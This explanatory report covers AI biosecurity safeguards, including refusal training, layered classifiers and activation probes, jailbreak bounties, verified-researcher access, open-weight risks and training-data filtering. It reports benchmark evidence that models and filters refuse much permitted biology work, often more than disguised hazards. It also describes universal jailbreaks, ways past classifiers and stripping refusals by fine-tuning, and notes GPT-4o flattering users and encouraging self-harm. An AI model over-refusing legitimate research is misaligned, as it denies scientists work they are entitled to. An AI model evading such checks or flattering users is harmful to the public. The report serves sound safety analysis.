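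Newer models can also work from written rules. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company's reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, can consider its safety policies while deciding how to respond. This should help with unfamiliar requests, because the model can apply a rule instead of relying on similar past examples. But it still has to judge the request from what the user chooses to reveal.

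### From flat refusals to partial answers

Early refusal training mostly taught models to say no. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a change for dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The company still trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests, but for other sensitive requests it trains them to give a general explanation without the practical detail. It hopes that experts can use these answers but novices can't.

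OpenAI considers step-by-step instructions and wet-lab troubleshooting risky in the wrong hands, and evidence from trials supports this. Novices in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed to gain most from having their errors corrected, so a model that explains the theory but won't diagnose a failed experiment withholds much of what would help novices, including those with honest aims.

To draw the boundary, OpenAI sorts biological content into three main categories, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for that product, sets out:

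- **Biological weaponization** covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual use** covers help that would make a real difference to someone working with a self-replicating biological agent, including someone developing a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use** covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do an experiment.

The company uses the same categories to train the model and to build the systems that monitor it. Most of the difficulty is in high-risk dual use, where the same answer could help a vaccine developer or an attacker.

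GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, but its safety overview for the model gives no separate figures for biology.

### Why biology strains refusal training

Unlike a request to write a threatening letter, a question about why cells died in a laboratory usually doesn't reveal the asker's purpose, because a student, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might all word it the same way.

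Attackers are so rare that even someone whose conversation contains a suspicious detail is probably harmless. Suppose that one in a million people who ask a certain question means harm, and that a suspicious detail is a thousand times as common in attackers' questions as in other people's. A model that refused everyone who included that detail would still turn away about a thousand innocent people for each attacker.

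The danger also builds up over many answers. In the threat model that OpenAI developed with outside biosecurity experts, an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over a similar period. Refusal training works on one response at a time, and each response in a long series may look acceptable.

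### Why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks work on only some questions, but a universal jailbreak works on most or all questions in a forbidden area. That would make it more useful for a long project, which would need many reliable answers.

Suppose a project needs 30 answers and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. The attacker would need 20 attempts per answer on average, or 600 in total, and the 570 failures would give the developer many chances to notice the attack. Someone with a universal jailbreak might need only about 30 attempts, with few or no failures.

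Anthropic therefore designed its stronger safeguards to interrupt long sequences of help with a weapon, not to stop every jailbreak that works on an isolated question or to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. OpenAI's rewards reflect the same priority. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would unlock all ten of its test questions, but only $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts.

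The weak point is the assumption that an attacker needs sustained help. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without the model, and that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. In Zhang and colleagues' long virology task, models didn't help, possibly because everyone had already received the right scientific paper. If so, pointing a novice to one document may help a lot, which is some reason for concern.

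Laboratory work seems to fit the assumption better. In Hong and colleagues' trial, novices with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 for someone who attended every session, and most still didn't finish. Anthropic's priority therefore seems reasonable, though less so for planning.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because they are based on a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The rules about permitted content are as important as the prohibitions, since a classifier trained only on dangerous examples might block anything that mentions a virus.

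Researchers then have Claude write many prompts and answers for each kind of content in the constitution. They translate these examples into other languages and rewrite them in different styles, including those of known jailbreaks. Each example comes from a particular rule, so the researchers already know whether the classifier should block it. They also add harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives. With this method, Anthropic doesn't have to collect thousands of real requests for help with weapons, which would be hard to find.

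The researchers use the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt, and the output classifier checks the model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Chat models normally display their answers as they write, so a check on the finished text would come too late unless every user had to wait for the full answer.

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, Anthropic can change a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining Claude. Refusal training is harder to adjust because it changes the model that also answers ordinary questions.

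### What the first version achieved

On the set of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They therefore stopped about 95 per cent of the attacks that refusal training had missed:

(86 − 4.4) ÷ 86 = 0.95

The classifiers increased computing by 23.7 per cent. Claude also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of users' harmless requests, or about 19 in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations. That is too few to be statistically significant, but if the estimate is right, it means 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

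Computer-generated attacks may be less inventive than human ones, so Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack an earlier prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None found one, but the prototype refused so many harmless requests and cost so much to run that it might not have been practical.

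In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system protected by classifiers for a week. The 339 people who got past at least the first of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. One of the four had what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another came close to one.

Finding no universal jailbreak in the prototype is weak evidence that it was any stronger than the public version. At the public version's average rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, there is a 44 per cent chance of finding none in the 3,000 hours spent on the prototype.

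Real attackers would have some disadvantages that the participants didn't. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas an attacker would have to judge that alone or test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could fix weaknesses as people found them. The four participants who answered every question still needed an average of 50 hours, according to Anthropic's later safeguards report. All the questions were about chemical weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence about biology.

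Anthropic tested classifiers on biology before using them on Claude Opus 4. They blocked all the prompts or answers in its own attack-planning trial and 72.3 per cent of those from the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic didn't expect them to block everything on the virology test, which leaves out the most hazardous material. If every model had had classifiers like these, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial would probably have gained much less on that test.

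### How the 2026 version saves money

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a new version, built in stages. The first stage replaced the separate checks on prompt and answer with an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. This caught more attacks, because some answers are hard to judge without the question, but it used 50 per cent more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

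Almost all conversations are harmless, so running the full check on each one wastes money. The researchers added a cheap check for every conversation and used the full check only on exchanges that looked suspicious. Many false alarms from the cheap check are acceptable because an alarm leads to a closer look, not a refusal.

The first cheap check was a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the full one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the full check costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the two together is:

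0.33 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that, so the next step was to find something even cheaper. The researchers used a linear probe, which reads the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while it processes text. Normally the model uses these numbers and then discards them. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

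*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*w*·*a* + *b*)))

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on one mid-sized model would take about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

During training, the researchers average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, because a probe that reacted to every suspicious word would raise far too many alarms. Suppose one token scores 10, which alone would mean near certainty of harm, and the other 15 score −2. The average is −1.25, which gives a probability of harm of only 22 per cent. A passage that is suspicious throughout still has a high average.

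The training labels caused another problem because they apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can start with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would lead the probe to give that opening an intermediate harm score. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest. The probe then receives little penalty for scoring an innocent opening as harmless, even in a harmful exchange, but a large one for giving a high score to any part of a harmless exchange.

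In the finished system, the probe uses almost no compute and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the full classifier, so average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 units. The final score for these exchanges is a weighted average, with 55 per cent from the probe and 45 per cent from the full classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that this combination worked better than either alone, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The drawback is that the full classifier never checks exchanges that the probe rates as safe.

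Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing required. With so little overhead, a developer has much less reason to leave out classifiers or restrict them to its most expensive models.

### Is the new version harder to break?

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

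| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then full check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full check | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

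The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts. If the newest system were no stronger, they would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between tests, which makes the rates harder to compare.

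Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. But the result depends on who is testing. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the version with the small classifier, yet experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. They all work at Anthropic, though they thank British and American government institutes for testing various versions.

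Anthropic says that refusals of harmless requests have fallen by 87 per cent. That is the drop from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent with the newest system, but the company described the 2025 figure at the time as an increase over the model's ordinary refusals. The old type of system in the table had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent, and the new rate is about a third lower than that. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate versions did. It blocks about one request in 2,000 across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, so the rate for biologists may be much higher.

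A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. A novice would struggle to notice the extra errors. But the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers might find others that reduce accuracy less.

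Testers still find ways past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reported in July 2026.

### OpenAI's system

OpenAI also combines refusal training with separate checks. In 2025 it gave o3 and o4-mini a monitor that looked for prompts about biological and chemical threats and instructed the model to withhold dangerous advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI described two levels of protection that run on all traffic for ChatGPT agent, which it released later that year.

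OpenAI's system differs from Anthropic's in its first check. Cunningham and colleagues explain that OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation is about biology, then runs a more computationally intensive check on those that are. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm from the start. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so OpenAI's first check may miss fewer harmful conversations. But it must also pass on a lot of innocent biology, so the second check requires more computation and has to make more of the difficult decisions.

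OpenAI found that few people can both break safeguards and tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous. For the most sophisticated tests of its safeguards, it therefore pairs biologists with people who are good at breaking them.

Having two layers helped when SecureBio tested one of OpenAI's November 2026 models before release. An early version of the model had almost stopped refusing one kind of dangerous request, but the full safeguards still blocked it. Developers can't always count on one layer to catch what the other misses, because a request unusual enough to confuse the model may also confuse the classifier.

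### Finding and repairing what gets through

Neither company expects its real-time checks to catch everything. Anthropic also examines conversations afterwards with more powerful classifiers, which can take longer because nobody is waiting for an answer. This can reveal jailbreaks the company didn't know about. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen passwords to accounts with fewer restrictions.

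Bounties give people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it. In 2025, Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works out to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of its biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. A bounty may fail if somebody else will pay more for the jailbreak, so Anthropic said it would compare its rewards with black-market prices.

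Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can train a classifier to recognise similar ones. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, which it divided by date. It had a language model write variations on the older attacks, trained a new classifier on them and tested it against the newer attacks, whose success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The share of harmless questions blocked in one set of advanced biology questions also rose, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

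With these measures in place, Anthropic expected in 2025 that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or 36 to 73 days a year. The company thought that such jailbreaks would usually weaken the model's answers, and that it could take more costly measures if they appeared more often than expected. The estimate is a judgement and excludes jailbreaks that their finders keep secret.

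The last layer of protection is enforcement against users. OpenAI combines automated detection with human review, bans people who ask for dangerous biological content and may report extreme cases to the police. After some users got detailed answers about biological weapons, OpenAI suspended their accounts but did not inform American law enforcement, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* (July 2026).

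The critical review *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards* expresses doubt that bans work at all. A ban probably does deter someone who is only curious or acting on impulse. It is less effective against a determined person, who may already have the answers by the time the company closes the account. Unless the company tells the police, that person can carry on without anyone else investigating.

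## What do the safeguards cost legitimate biologists?

Helpful and harmful biology are hard to tell apart, according to Anthropic. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

Disease surveillance and basic virology also require knowledge that could be misused. Public-health scientists who track a virus want to know which changes might help it spread, as would somebody trying to start an epidemic. Virologists who study how viruses cause disease need much of the same knowledge, even if they aren't developing a product.

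The wording of a question rarely shows why someone is asking it, and an attacker asked for a reason can claim to be developing a vaccine. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

### Why most alarms are false

Because attackers are so rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless conversations. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of 100 million conversations are malicious. A filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the rest:

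malicious conversations flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless conversations flagged: 99,999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400,000

Only about one flag in 4,200 is right.

A slower, more careful check of the flagged conversations makes the remaining flags much more accurate. If it clears 99 per cent of the harmless conversations and keeps 95 per cent of the malicious ones, 4,000 harmless and 90 malicious conversations remain flagged, so about one flag in 45 is correct. That assumes the two checks make different mistakes. Even then, one flag is far too little evidence for banning someone.

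Developers therefore also look at whole accounts. Someone who has 20 conversations, each with a 0.4 per cent chance of a false flag, has about one chance in 15,000 of collecting three or more. But some people's work triggers more false flags than others'. A virologist whose work sets off the filter in one conversation out of ten has a 32 per cent chance of collecting three or more over 20 conversations. Counting flags would pick out virologists as well as attackers, so a reviewer has to check how the account has been used. A wrong verdict can affect a scientist's later work, since GPT-6 Astra can be stricter with users whom OpenAI has flagged.

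Rates measured across all traffic don't show this uneven burden. If 1 per cent of the conversations in the example concern professional biology, and all the false flags fall on them, the filter flags 40 per cent of biologists' conversations. On the same assumptions, the 0.05 per cent refusal rate of Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers would be 5 per cent for biologists, or 50 per cent if professional biology made up only 0.1 per cent of the traffic.

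### What tests on biology show

Refusal rates are much higher in tests that contain only biology questions. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested models on legitimate questions designed to expose over-refusal. Anthropic's safeguards blocked 33.1 per cent of them for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Google's safeguards for Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's for o4-mini blocked none. A company that builds a biology assistant on one of these Claude models can't reverse the refusals, however permissive its own filter is.

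The results depend heavily on what the questions ask for. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The task stayed the same, but the protein ranged from a harmless human one to one from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a SecureBio benchmark, asked 52 models 144 harmless biology questions, many of them on subjects close to dangerous ones. Six models that took both tests refused these shares:

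| Model | Design tasks, harmless protein | Design tasks, dual-use protein | BioTIER's harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | About 2% or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2–5% |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the harmless questions but refused more than half of the harmless design tasks. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, like those a student would ask, while the design tasks require a working method, like requests from a professional. A model that rarely refuses students may therefore be of little use to researchers.

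BioTIER also has 149 questions on dual-use research that models are supposed to refuse to answer for the general public. A model with a perfect score would therefore refuse to help many virologists, unless the developer could verify them.

Weidener and colleagues measure how selectively a model refuses by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless proteins from its rate for dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, at 79 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67, but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 23 because it refused 77 per cent of the harmless tasks, up from 33 per cent. Both Claude models refused every dual-use task, so the test could not have shown an improvement there. Opus 4.7's safeguards might still be better at stopping disguised requests. The dual-use tasks also had a plausible research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't clearly the right target.

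Disguised hazards are harder to catch. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 routine tasks adapted from published research with 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

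Most of these refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had done any reasoning. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. This suggests that the filters were reacting to alarming words. The comparison puts such filters at a disadvantage, because the routine tasks were full of these words and the experts who wrote the hazardous tasks had avoided them, as a competent attacker would.

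Refusals do more damage when a model works through a long task by itself, because one refusal can end the whole task. If each of 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of triggering a refusal, 33 per cent of tasks will fail (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### Complaints and adjustments

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. A June 2026 essay, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, objected that such rules would stop people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

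In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The change mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, requests involving life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model.

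When a biologist's request is rerouted to another model instead of refused, the biologist still gets an answer, but it may be much worse. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent and Opus 5 scored 29.0 per cent. The benchmark isn't specific to biology, so this is only a rough guide to what biologists lose.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a subscriber also describes more than a year of unpredictable refusals of routine biology tasks, which make the tool hard to rely on near a deadline. One post can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

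### Access for verified scientists

Both companies are trying to solve this by verifying scientists and relaxing the safeguards for them. If verified scientists account for three-quarters of the 400,000 false flags in the earlier example, exempting them would leave 100,000 and raise the share of flags that are correct from one in 4,200 to about one in 1,050.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out how vetted organisations can use its main models for approved work such as vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. An applicant has to prove its identity and show that the research fits its institution's mission. The terms also call for ways to report misconduct, controls on staff who might misuse the access, and a named person to watch for insider threats. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Except for some government bodies,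 they must also cover claims against OpenAI that arise from a breach of the terms.

OpenAI has a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the model was initially limited to selected enterprise customers. In September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also pays for access for selected developers and government partners working on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes.

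Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards that allow professional research and development in the life sciences, while the model's other safeguards stay on. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and in September only American organisations had access. Anthropic also offers scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but these don't remove the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution has to apply, and biologists and chemists are still limited to Opus models.

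These conditions are easiest for large institutions to meet. A small company may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats, and an independent researcher or amateur has no institution to vouch for them. A student depends on a supervisor or university to apply. The OpenAI subscriber argues that broad restrictions are especially damaging in Brazil and other countries where scientists already have less access to computing, software and laboratory supplies. AI tools could narrow that gap, but restrictions could widen it if institutions in richer countries qualify more easily.

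Working for a respectable employer does not guarantee good intentions, as the 2001 anthrax letters suggest. Verification is good at keeping out novices, who rarely have the backing of a laboratory, but less effective against experts. That is a reason to keep monitoring verified accounts, as OpenAI's conditions require institutions to do.

### How wide should the blocked area be?

Anthropic has argued for both narrow and wide safeguards. In May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that the company wasn't trying to block every such misuse. He said, "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious." That September, Anthropic still described its classifiers as blocking "a narrow class" of information. A year later, Fable 5 was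 rerouting the whole fields of virology, toxicology and molecular design.

A change in the threat explains much of the difference. In 2025 the main concern was novices seeking known weapons, and a filter can block much of what they would need without blocking most research. Fable 5's safeguards are also meant to stop malicious experts, who ask the same kind of questions as legitimate researchers, so a filter that stops them will also stop many of those researchers.

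Marshall and colleagues argue that safeguards should be narrow because only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. They think models should refuse to give that fraction to almost everyone, give dual-use material only to verified researchers, and give the rest to anyone. The June essay adds that broad restrictions could slow the discovery of treatments, which would also lead to deaths.

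Defenders of wider safeguards can reply that an attacker could evade narrow ones by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic's safeguards therefore also cover a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The company also says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

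That is a good argument for a temporary margin, but not for blocking professional virology indefinitely. Anthropic blocks that work because it is dual-use, not because it is misclassified. A better classifier can shrink the margin, but only verification can give virologists access without giving it to everyone.

The main argument for wide safeguards is that a single pandemic could do more harm than inconveniencing a huge number of scientists. Suppose a wider filter in the earlier example catches 97 malicious conversations instead of 95, but flags 2 per cent of harmless ones instead of 0.4 per cent. It flags about 800,000 more harmless conversations for each extra malicious one it catches. If every false flag wastes ten minutes, that comes to about 133,000 hours, or 75 years of full-time work. If one such malicious conversation in 10,000 would have led to an attack that killed a million people,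 catching it saves an expected 100 lives, which is easily worth the time. If the chance is one in 100 million, catching it saves an expected 0.01 lives, and the lost time is much harder to justify.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the calculation assumes that a wider filter catches more attackers. Wintermute and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since filters that blocked many routine tasks still missed concealed hazards. Developers can also improve a filter without making it much broader. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5 per cent of risky questions, up from 45.5 per cent, while its refusal rate for harmless ones had changed by no more than about two percentage points.

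Wintermute and colleagues propose different standards for a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists, an approach both sides could accept. Under that approach, wide blocking on the most powerful public models seems reasonable, as long as legitimate scientists can get verified quickly wherever they work. In September 2026, Anthropic's programme was still far from offering such verification.

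## What protects against models without safeguards?

A company can filter conversations, verify scientists and ban accounts only while it controls access to the model. It loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Protection then has to come from what the developer did before release and from checks outside the model.

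### Why open weights change the problem

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, because people already had their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to show that an open release is irreversible. It puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month.

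Nobody can monitor all the copies either, so no company can notice a suspicious series of questions or close an account. Users can switch off any separate classifier that comes with the model, and further training can weaken the model's own refusals. People sometimes do this by accident when they adapt a model for an innocent purpose. Others do it deliberately, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of altered text models already exist.

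Many open-weight models refuse fairly few dangerous requests to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious closed model tested refused almost all the prompts that a public model should refuse, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half.

Open models also have benefits. Scientists can examine them directly, and organisations can use them without sending private data to an AI company. Casper and colleagues add that open models spread power more widely and let outsiders do safety research on systems close to the frontier. A ban would therefore slow some of that research.

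### How far behind are open models?

Safeguards on closed models can keep a new ability out of general circulation for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer general estimate as of late October.

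Four months may be too low an estimate of how far open-weight models lag, even in general ability. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged one leading open-weight model to be about eight months behind. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that the gap may be almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months, while AISI found four to five months on a set of narrow tasks.

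The gap between open and proprietary models could be wider in biology. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a report from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, says a shortage of data will widen it, because companies are building closed biological datasets to get ahead of their competitors and the makers of open models can't easily copy them. But specialised biological models, such as those trained on protein sequences, usually come with open weights, so a lag measured on chat models doesn't apply to them.

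Four months is only a rough guide to the lag in biology until researchers measure it more directly, which they could do with the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio calculates that index by the same method as Epoch AI's general index.

A lag also does not protect against abilities that open models already have. On Epoch AI's general index, several open-weight models from spring 2026 scored slightly higher than o3, one of the models that novices used in the Active Site trial. The trial may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much recent open models can help a beginner, though it is out of date as evidence about the best closed models.

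### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Besides training a model to refuse, developers can try to keep it from learning dangerous material by removing the relevant documents from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a list. About 92 per cent passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest as hazardous or ordinary biology. It used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had caught, including a lot of harmless science.

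The researchers measured the effect with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They first removed some of the questions, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. On one version of the cleaned test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects didn't drop.

The researchers then retrained the models on biology papers to see how quickly the missing knowledge came back. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge at all, though it quickly undid the defence the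 researchers used for comparison.

This is a large improvement on earlier methods, but the amount of retraining is still small. The models originally learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the retraining used. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training text would be harder to get, and note that the dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also conclude that the computing would be cheap for someone who already had suitable text. How long the protection lasts therefore depends largely on how hard that text is to assemble, which nobody has measured well.

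Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, made it much harder for the models to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

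O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if it only repeats a document the user could find and read. That is true for an expert, but a novice may need the document explained. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using documents it is given, but this weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because the company could give verified scientists a library of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

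Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A likely reason is that a model can learn a fact from whichever documents remain, so a filter has to remove nearly all the documents that contain it.

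Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other tasks. The effect was larger in bigger models. However, retraining restored most of the lost ability with modest computing, so the researchers call filtering moderately effective but not durable.

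A newer method combines filtering with training that suppresses dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested it using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, restoring the model's medical knowledge took 20 times as much retraining as it did with filtering alone. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it took only three times as much.

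The larger figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the amount of text rose from 0.1 million tokens to 2.1 million, which is a few dozen books at most. The model also got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The method could matter a great deal for large models if its advantage keeps growing with model size, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

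Because others can alter an open-weight model, its developer needs to test altered versions as well as the one it plans to publish. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained a private copy, which could use a web browser, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology. They were imitating an attacker who has strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

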